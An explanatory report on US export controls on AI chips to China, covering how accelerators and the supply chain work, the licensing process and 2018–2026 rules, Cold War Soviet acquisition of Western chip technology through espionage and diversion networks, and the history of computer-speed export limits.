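# Export controls on advanced chips and the semiconductor gap between the United States and China

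## What are advanced chips and export controls?

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain places or users, or for certain uses. States have long applied such rules to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Since October 2022, US controls have covered the whole of China for the most capable computing chips, which are used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and for the machines that make those chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which build some of these machines, have aligned parts of their rules with the US ones. Since November 2026, the US rules have also covered Chinese companies that rent large amounts of computing power in other countries.

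### What makes a chip an AI accelerator

A chip, or semiconductor, is a piece of silicon that carries billions of tiny electronic switches called transistors. In an ordinary processor, such as the CPU of a laptop or server, the transistors form from a few to a few hundred cores. Each core can quickly run a long and varied list of instructions in which one step often depends on the last. An AI accelerator gives up most of that versatility to do arithmetic in bulk. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens.

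Chips built for bulk arithmetic suit AI because most of the computation in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, is multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables that each have n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications, because the result has n² entries and each entry is a sum of n products. If n is 1,000, that is a billion multiplications. No entry depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, put nearly 17,000 such units on its 2022 H100 chip, along with special circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step.

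The units sit idle when numbers don't reach them in time, so a chip's speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory. In the example above, the chip uses each number it fetches in 1,000 multiplications, so fetching need not hold up the arithmetic. Training, in which a model learns from data, is mostly work of this kind. But when a model answers a single user, the chip multiplies a table by one column of numbers and uses each number in the table only once, so it spends longer fetching than calculating. For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The hardware has to read all 140 gigabytes for every word or fragment of a word in the answer, which takes 40 milliseconds at 3.5 terabytes a second, however fast the arithmetic is. High-bandwidth memory (HBM),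 which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor, shortens this time.

That model would not fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so its operator would have to split it across at least two chips. Companies that train the largest models split the work across tens of thousands. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links between them leave much of the added computing capacity unused.

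A chip can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes how Nvidia used this in designing chips for China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces dual-use controls, restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then released the A800 for China, with a link of 400 gigabytes a second, compared with the A100's 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a related chip, the H800, for a language model. After BIS restricted the A800 and H800 too, Nvidia offered the H20, which had fewer cores than the H100 but kept fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. BIS has rewritten its performance formulas partly in response to such designs.

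### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's engineers laid out the H100 chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software, since nobody could place its roughly 80 billion transistors by hand. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sent the design file to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' chips).

To make chips, machines coat a silicon disc, called a wafer, with light-sensitive chemicals, print a pattern on it with ultraviolet light, etch the pattern into the surface and repeat the process for each layer. Finishing a wafer takes months. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light; older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV). The industry labels each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres, though the label no longer describes the size of a feature on the chip, as it once did. The leading node was 65 nanometres in 2005 and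 3 in 2022, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A wafer has room for about sixty chips as large as the H100, and some come out with defects. The usable share, called the yield, largely determines what each chip costs.

Memory makers meanwhile stack thin memory chips and wire them together vertically to make HBM. TSMC then packages the processor with its HBM, placing them side by side on a slice of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. A server maker typically builds eight of these packages into one machine, together with ordinary processors and network equipment, and a data centre operator installs thousands of these machines. Customers elsewhere can then rent the computing power over a network without having the hardware themselves.

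Very few companies dominate most of these steps.

| Step | Leading firms | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD; Google and Amazon for their own data centres | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Lithography machines | ASML (the only seller of EUV machines); Nikon and Canon for DUV | Netherlands, Japan |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
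| Foundry work at the leading nodes | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others | Taiwan, United States |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and many smaller operators | United States and elsewhere |

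This concentration makes export controls practical. A government that wants to keep advanced chips from a buyer needs the cooperation of a few dozen companies, nearly all of them in the United States or friendly countries. A buyer that ASML turns away, for example, cannot get EUV machines elsewhere. Advanced factories outside the United States also depend on American software and tools. Washington has used that dependence to claim authority over chips made abroad, under the foreign direct product rule.

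The supply chain widens at its end, where assemblers, resellers and data centres in many countries handle the finished servers, so no single refusal there can cut off supply. China also controls supplies that American firms need. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security told makers of chip design (EDA) software that they needed a licence to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

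### How a licence works

The chip rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which restored the President's statutory power over dual-use exports (Congressional Research Service, 2020). *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) discusses the act alongside the other authorities under which the United States restricts exports, including those of arms and nuclear materials. BIS implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which most goods exported from the United States need no licence.

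Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order for AI servers from a company in Shanghai. To find out whether it needs an export licence, the maker first looks up the servers' classification number on the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. The maker then checks the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, lists Iran, North Korea and Belarus among the other members. The most capable servers need a licence for export to China, whoever the buyer is.

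A less capable product might still need an export licence because of who will use it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive specified items only under licence, because US officials judge that they are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. The intended use can also trigger the requirement, for instance when the seller knows that a chip will go into a supercomputer in China. This knowledge standard limits the seller's responsibility for what the customer does later.

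Some sales qualify for a licence exception. Otherwise the company applies to BIS for a licence, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the application. Each department separately recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Disagreements go first to an interagency Operating Committee, then to the chair of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. An executive order gives BIS 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President.

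The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption. The October 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

BIS can attach conditions to a licence and check the customer before approval or after delivery. Officials from the reviewing agencies told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions it removed were redundant or conflicted with its standard provisions. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 218 posts in fiscal 2024, one more than in 2013.

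In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds, approved 85% of them and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The article also reports that chip licences took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, based on data that an industry association collected from its members. The two averages cover different goods, so the apparent doubling is only a rough sign of delay. The 85% approval rate also does not show how likely BIS is to approve an application to export advanced chips to China.

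Shipping without a required licence can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, according to the *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can also impose an administrative penalty of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar the offender from exporting. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that the government did not adjust it for 2026. Twice the transaction value is the larger penalty for any sale above about $187,000, and a single eight-chip AI server can cost more than that.

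Companies have been penalized for violating export controls. Cadence, one of the design-software firms in the table, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service puts its penalties at about $213 million.

### Why the United States controls chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given military and intelligence reasons for the controls from the start. It told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that China could use advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. GAO gives the example of using AI to model nuclear explosions, which takes enormous amounts of data and calculation. In a later statement on its October 2023 rules, BIS described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military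 advantage".

Officials have also wanted to keep a lead over China. In September 2022, a month before the first country-wide rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but would now seek as large a lead as possible in fields such as advanced chips. This goal is much more demanding than keeping chips out of weapons laboratories, because it requires holding back a whole industry, including civilian firms. The Congressional Research Service counts slowing China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry among the purposes of US policy.

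The remote-access rule of November 2026 has a narrower stated purpose. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop customers from getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries. The same announcement commits the United States to promoting its technology worldwide for legitimate commercial use. ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's official term for AI since autumn 2026.)

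One objection to country-wide controls is that these chips go mostly to civilian customers, including cloud companies, internet firms, hospitals and universities. The controls restrict all of them to reach a minority of military users, and they also cost American suppliers revenue. Some critics would lift the chip controls altogether, partly in the hope of keeping Chinese companies reliant on American products.

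Separating civilian buyers from military ones would answer the objection, if it could be done. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that the US system assumed a clear distinction between the two. BIS argued in its October 2022 rule that Chinese government policy had blurred it. Under military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian organisations and the armed forces, an exporter may be unable to tell where its product will end up. If BIS is right, screening buyers one at a time will miss many military users, and a rule that covers every buyer in China becomes easier to defend. But that defence depends on evidence that chips, or the work done on them, actually pass from civilian buyers to the armed forces, which a statement of policy does not provide.

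### The main US steps, 2018 to November 2026

The early restrictions applied mostly to named companies and left much of the trade unrestricted. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. The Congressional Research Service is the source for these figures and for most of the steps described below up to September 2025.

- August 2018: The Export Control Reform Act becomes law.
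- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List.
- May 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei.
- December 2020: BIS puts SMIC, China's largest foundry, on the Entity List.
- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- January 2023: BIS extends those controls to Macau.
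- 17 October 2023: BIS revises and widens the 2022 controls.
- December 2024: BIS adds controls on HBM and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and new checks for foundries and packaging firms.
- April 2025: The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 in China.
- 13 May 2025: Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as GAO (2026) records.
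- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- September 2025: BIS withdraws standing authorisations for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China.
- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert.

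## How did the Soviet bloc obtain Western chip technology?

The controls on China have a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced computers, chips and chipmaking machines from the Soviet Union and its partners in Eastern Europe. The Soviet bloc got a great deal of this technology anyway, through open purchases, espionage and smuggling. Its own industry still trailed the West in both the quality and quantity of its chips.

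How much the leaks helped the Soviet bloc depended partly on what leaked. A finished chip helps only the machine it goes into. A design lets another factory try to make the same chip. A tool, such as a furnace or a tester, helps that factory make many chips, as long as somebody can run and repair it. Production know-how, the practised skill of keeping hundreds of process steps within tolerance, is hard to smuggle because most of it rests with the people who do the work. American officials called all of this "technology". The Congressional Research Service (1982) gives a definition that includes know-how, critical materials, manufacturing and test equipment, and end products.

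### CoCom and its rule of unanimity

Western governments coordinated their embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which operated from about 1949 until March 1994. Its members met in Paris and eventually included the United States, nearly all of NATO, Japan and Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on three lists of controlled goods: weapons, nuclear goods, and dual-use industrial goods, which included computers and chipmaking tools. Each government enforced the lists through its own licensing laws.

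A CoCom member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception. For the more sensitive goods, every other member had to consent, so any one government could block those sales. The United States used that power after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, when it stopped approving most exceptions. Changes to the lists also had to be unanimous, so a single government could keep a new item off them or an obsolete one on them. Computers became obsolete quickly, which caused more trouble with the speed limits of the 1990s. Austria, Switzerland and Sweden traded with both sides and did not belong to CoCom.

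American policy began to separate products from know-how in the 1970s. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss describes a review of computer exports that he led for President Nixon. The reviewers reasoned that the Soviet Union, short of foreign currency, would spend it on the most powerful machines, which were also the most useful for nuclear weapons calculations and codebreaking. On their advice, in March 1974 Nixon moderately raised the limit on the power of computers that firms could sell, banned sales of the largest ones and restricted sales of the technology for making them.

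The embargo also cost its members business, much of it with one another, because exporters also needed licences to sell to many customers in friendly countries. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that the American economy lost $9.3 billion, about 0.2% of the country's output, and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of the controls. Any such figure depends on a guess about what firms would have sold without them.

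### Engineers and copied designs

In the earliest case, two American electrical engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, brought the technology with them. They had worked on military electronics and belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. Both disappeared in 1950. According to Steven Usdin's *Engineering Communism* (2005), they went to Prague and then to Leningrad, where they ran a design laboratory under new names. Their team built small computers, including one for controlling submarine weapons, and in 1962 they helped persuade the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to back a new centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, outside Moscow.

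Weiss credits two former members of the Rosenberg ring, whom he does not name, with setting up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. He probably gives them too much credit, since Soviet officials had plans of their own. The two men had also left the United States years before the first integrated circuit, or chip, was built there in 1958. They brought general engineering skill and a habit of following American work, but could not have brought a method for making chips.

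By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had several incompatible families of computers and little software for any of them. Its leaders decided, over the objections of some Soviet designers, to build a common family compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. East European allies joined the project, and the machines became known as Ryad. Their builders copied mainly the architecture, meaning the instructions and conventions that programs rely on, so that a Ryad could run IBM software. They still had to make the machines from parts their own factories could supply.

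The first Ryad computers appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/370. The Soviet radio ministry then asked for documents on three 370 models and their operating system, and the KGB was to get them from IBM, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The KGB also obtained Western disk memory systems, which Soviet engineers used for disk drives in a military version of the Ryad. Later Soviet minicomputers were modeled on the PDP-11 and VAX machines of the American company DEC.

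Soviet engineers copied the circuits of Western chips. An engineer can open the package, photograph the silicon layer by layer, trace the transistors and wires, and redraw the pattern for another factory. The Soviet KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and its makers carried over the American part number. Soviet factories also copied a family of simpler chips from Texas Instruments, and the copies went into strategic and tactical weapons from the mid-1970s.

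American analysts expected this method to become harder as chips grew more complex. The 8080 had only a few thousand transistors, but an engineer copying a mid-1980s chip had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and then master the processing steps. Photographs help least with the processing, because they show the finished pattern but not the temperatures, gases and timings that produced it.

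### Line X and the Farewell documents

Soviet agencies bought Western technology openly where they could. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a state committee that allocated scarce hard currency to Western goods not under export controls and turned to the intelligence services when legal routes failed. The Soviets also wanted Western technology because it cut the cost of military programmes and freed resources for other work, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*.

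From 1970, a KGB unit called Directorate T ran the collection of scientific intelligence. Its field officers were known as Line X, and some travelled with trade delegations. Weiss writes that leading figures in the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly all the American chip and computer firms to the tour, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

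In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel in Directorate T who evaluated what Line X collected, became a source for French intelligence. Under the code name Farewell, he handed over about 4,000 documents, which identified more than 200 Line X officers and listed what Soviet agencies had obtained and what they still wanted. The technology they had obtained included radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors. Documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar, for example, gave Soviet designers signal-processing methods for their own fighters and saved them, by their own estimate, about five years.

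It is less clear how often the collectors succeeded. Weiss says that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says that the wider military programme Line X served met about one-third of its requirements each year, in whole or in part. The figures may be compatible if officers met many requirements a year or two late, but neither is a reliable success rate on its own.

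Western governments used the documents to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss had also proposed and helped devise a scheme to feed Line X doctored goods. He writes that altered chips reached Soviet military equipment and that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, but apart from his own account and a press report, he offers little evidence of the scheme's effects.

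### Buying a chip factory

American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Cubans Got Advanced U.S. Technology* said Soviet demand had shifted from Western chips to the equipment that makes them. Werner Bruchhausen, a West German living in Los Angeles, supplied some of it. He incorporated four companies in California in October 1974, all at one address, and later added eight more. Asselin's 1982 Senate staff summary, reposted as *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, records purchases worth more than $10.5 million between 1977 and 1980 and over 300 shipments, none of them properly licensed. Most went first to associated firms in West Germany, then through Switzerland, Austria or another country to the Soviet bloc.

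A Soviet state purchasing agency sent orders to the West German firms, which passed them to agents in California. The agents told American manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported from Bruchhausen's trial that one company would buy a machine and another, in the same office, would ship it. Canby's (1992) appeal court opinion in *United States of America v. Werner Bruchhausen* describes two sets of invoices. Bruchhausen received the true set, while customs officers saw a set showing a tenth of the value, which he thought would make them less likely to open the crates. The agents described computers on export declarations as "electrical" or "meters".

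Lara Baker, a specialist in Soviet computing at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, examined about 400 of the network's air waybills and concluded that the purchases added up to at least one complete plant for processing integrated circuits. The purchases included saws for cutting silicon crystals, equipment for making masks (the stencils used to print a pattern), computer-aided design systems, testers, and machines for attaching wires and packaging chips. Baker's testimony appears in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982).

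The network usually shipped four of each item, and Baker suspected that two were for production and two for spares. Based on the shipping records, Baker expected a medium-sized plant that could make good circuits for military electronics, but such records cannot show how many working chips the plant produced.

Bruchhausen avoided arrest until 1985. In 1987 a judge sentenced him to 15 years for wire fraud, but an appeals court reversed the convictions in 1992. The manufacturers had been paid in full, and the judges did not accept that losing control over where their machines went after the sale was a loss of property.

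Richard Mueller, another West German trader, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large DEC VAX computers, with related hardware and software, to the Soviet Union. Dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany had acquired them from the United States, and Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment en route. The Soviet Union wanted the computers as tools for designing chips.

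### The 1985 assessment

In September 1985, the Office of the Secretary of Defense released an unsigned white paper that was the US government's fullest public account of these efforts. The CIA probably wrote it. Robert M. Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy and remarked that the recipient might "find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

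The analysts described two Soviet programmes. In one, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK) collected weapons designers' requests for documents and single samples, and had about half a billion roubles a year to spend. In the other, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services acquired production equipment in quantity. The main method was diversion, moving a controlled item to a user, place or use that its declared sale did not cover. More than 300 firms in over 30 countries took part.

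In one year of the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces and 10 machines for aligning masks, among other tools. Over about a decade they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some subject to export controls and some not. Until 1980 they could also buy electronics-grade silicon legally, and they acquired hundreds of tons of it. Analysts attributed Soviet progress largely to the equipment, and estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985.

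Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger used these estimates to claim that the West was subsidising the Soviet military buildup, and said that some 5,000 Soviet projects a year had benefited. But by his own breakdown in the Los Angeles Times (1985), Western technology started only 5% of these projects and changed the direction of 2%. It raised the technical level of 66% and eliminated or shortened research stages in 27%.

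The estimate of a four-to-six-year lag is hard to reconcile with a later one. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, science adviser to the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed the West in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. Even if Soviet progress had stopped in 1985, a lag of four to six years would have grown only to 10 to 12 by the time the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. So the two figures measure different things, or one of them is wrong. The lower figure may describe the best chips a Soviet plant could make, while the higher one may describe what the industry delivered in quantity.

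### Why copying did not close the gap

The 1985 estimate suggests that breaches of the embargo helped Soviet industry, as they should have if the embargo was holding it back. The lag shrank in the decade when the Western tools arrived. But smuggled tools came without the maker's support. Baker expected the plant's high-pressure oxidation systems, which treat silicon wafers under precise control, to need spare parts by 1982, and only a few companies, all Western, made such systems. Line X also never acquired the design of a supercomputer.

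The denial of Western technology does not easily explain why an industry with thousands of Western machines and copies of Western designs kept needing more. Baker thought the weakness was in serial production, the routine manufacture of goods in large quantities. Given enough resources, Soviet engineers could make a few of almost anything, including the first spacecraft to carry a person into orbit. But their factories earned credit for quantity, not quality. Managers followed plans fixed years ahead, so a factory might keep making an obsolete product after it had learned to make a better one. Weiss likewise describes poor quality control and managers who struggled to turn laboratory results into products.

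Small lapses do more damage in chipmaking than in most industries. Suppose a process has 300 steps and a chip has the same independent chance of surviving each one. If that chance is 99.9%, about 74% of the chips work, but if it is 99%, only about 5% do. Two factories with the same design and similar machines can therefore produce very different shares of working chips.

Copying also kept the Soviet industry behind, because engineers who start from a finished product can shorten the delay but not eliminate it. Intel began selling the 8080 in 1974, and by the time Soviet factories were producing their version later in the decade, Intel was moving on to the 8086.

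The embargo and Soviet incentives probably worked together to cause the lag. Western toolmakers sold installation, training and repairs with their machines, and the embargo cut Soviet factories off from most of that help. Soviet incentives then made it harder for the factories to learn the same things alone. The evidence does not show how much of the lag came from each. Still, the analysts who credited Western tools with narrowing the gap expected it to widen again as circuits became more complex, which suggests they did not think tools and samples would be enough.

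Baker expected controls, at most, to slow the transfer of technology and make it more expensive. Even a delay mattered because the Soviet military took the best of what industry produced. Baker wanted officials to stop trying to control everything and concentrate on the items Soviet buyers needed most.

### Where the comparison with China fails

Soviet factories mostly had to learn from Western machines without the manufacturers' help. Chinese factories bought their machines openly for decades, and the manufacturers' engineers installed and serviced them. The $10.5 million that Bruchhausen's network spent in four years is tiny, even adjusted for inflation, compared with the $6.8 billion of American chipmaking equipment that went to China in 2021.

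China also had access to people with production experience. Soviet specialists learned about Western factories mainly from short visits or stolen documents, whereas many Chinese chip engineers trained or worked in the United States and Taiwan. Richard Chang, who founded SMIC in 2000, had spent about twenty years at Texas Instruments and then run a foundry in Taiwan.

Chinese chipmakers also have different incentives from Soviet ones. Soviet plants worked to meet a state plan and had no real civilian market. Chinese foundries receive large state subsidies, but they also sell to phone and appliance makers, many of which could buy from TSMC or another foreign supplier if the chips were poor or late. China assembles much of the world's electronics and imports hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, so a Chinese factory that learns to make a chip well can sell to far more buyers,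 and learn from far more production runs, than any Soviet plant could.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is a looser coalition because it gives no member a veto over another's exports. The United States has to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of a chipmaking machine, or fall back on the foreign direct product rule.

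## What happened when limits were set by computer speed?

In the early 1980s an American company needed a licence to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made that impractical, because manufacturers around the world were producing millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for the first models, including IBM's PC-XT. Officials then focused the controls on the fastest machines, so they had to decide how fast a computer must be to count as a supercomputer. They set a numerical limit in 1991, and by 2002 they had raised it almost a thousandfold because ordinary computers kept exceeding it.

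### How officials rated a computer

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales. At first they controlled models by name, using a list of the ten or so fastest, according to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. In June 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

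To rate a computer, an engineer multiplied each processor's peak speed by 1/3 + w/96, where w was the length in bits of the numbers it handled. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. If the processors shared one memory, each one after the first counted for three-quarters of its rating, so four processors of 100 MTOPS gave the computer a rating of 325 MTOPS. The calculation needed only the machine's specifications and worked for any design. But it largely ignored how quickly the machine could move data and entirely ignored its software, so two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on a real problem.

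From January 1996 the limit also depended on the destination, because the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, while countries in Tier 4, including Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in Tier 3, where civilian buyers could get faster machines without a licence than military buyers could. Most of the figures below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for Congress.

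| Agreed or announced | Limit | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers, under the US–Japan agreement |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same |
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Tier 3 |
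| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Tier 3 |

Between 1991 and 2002, the limit doubled about every 13 months. This rate is rough because the 1991 figure defined a supercomputer for all destinations, while the 2002 figure applied only to Tier 3.

### Why the limits did not last

By early 1993, Silicon Graphics was making office workstations that exceeded the 195 MTOPS limit. When President Clinton visited the company, an employee challenged him to raise it. Chinese buyers also benefited from faster, cheaper computers. In 1999, the Washington Post's Michael Laris described a geology institute in Beijing where an American supercomputer that had cost more than $300,000 sat unused under a tarpaulin. The institute had replaced it with a desktop-sized Sun machine that cost $20,000 and was 562 times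 faster.

New desktop computers in 2004 typically ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. A desktop rated at 8,000 would have been classed as a supercomputer in 1991, at 41 times the limit. In 1996 a civilian buyer in Beijing would still have needed a licence for it, and a military buyer would have needed one even for a desktop rated at 6,000. Thirty-two of the 8,000-MTOPS desktops together would have rated 194,000 MTOPS, even with each one after the first counted at three-quarters of its speed. That was over the 2004 limit for China, but a buyer could import the 32 machines separately without a licence.

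Linked computers can replace a large one when the problem divides easily. In a weather forecast, for example, each computer can work on one patch of the map and exchange results with its neighbours. In December 2000 GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for Tier 3 was 28,000. It concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

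However, a cluster's rating can overstate what it can do. If 5% of a program has to run on a single machine, 100 machines will finish it only about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of machines will finish it more than 20 times as fast. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running them was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The controls could therefore still slow buyers down and give them more work, even when they could not stop them from getting the computing power.

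GAO and two other bodies that studied the controls in 2000 and 2001 called for an end to MTOPS. In December 2005, Wassenaar Arrangement members agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added to US rules. The new measure counts additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations rely on. Its formula multiplies each processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. A computer with ordinary processors therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second.

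The new measure suited scientific computers better, but it did not stop buyers from linking machines that fell below the limit. It also became outdated, as MTOPS had, and BIS has since raised the limit to 70. For AI chips, BIS now uses total processing performance (TPP), which rates the chip instead of the whole computer.

### Where a limit can be defended

Goodman and colleagues proposed setting the limit between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers that a country of concern can get anyway, because it builds them itself or because too many are in circulation to track. Setting the limit any lower would burden exporters without stopping the buyer. The upper bound is the least computing power needed by any important military application that cannot already run on freely available machines, since a higher limit would release computers that the controls are meant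 to withhold. Once freely available machines can run every important application, no limit is worth having.

For mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research and design tasks started at about 7,000, and a group of operational tasks, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, started at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test. But the study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, passing the starting points of both groups. It recommended a review at least once a year.

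The government's 1996 limit for civilian buyers, 7,000 MTOPS, was at the top of this range. The limit for military buyers, 2,000 MTOPS, was far below the range, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that limit.

GAO's 1998 review found little evidence behind the lower bound. The study suggested that officials would lose track of a model once enough units had been sold, but it put that number anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because American companies dominated the market and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls. This weakens the study's case but does not refute it, because the study also raised concerns about resale. It argued that manufacturers lose track of machines that customers replace after a couple of years,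 but did not measure how many of those machines reached countries of concern.

The upper bound is uncertain too, since it depends on how long a user can wait. The crew of a ship under attack needs an answer in seconds, while an aircraft designer can leave a simulation running overnight. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Stanford study also based its bound on American military uses, because its researchers had too little information about what other countries could do with the machines.

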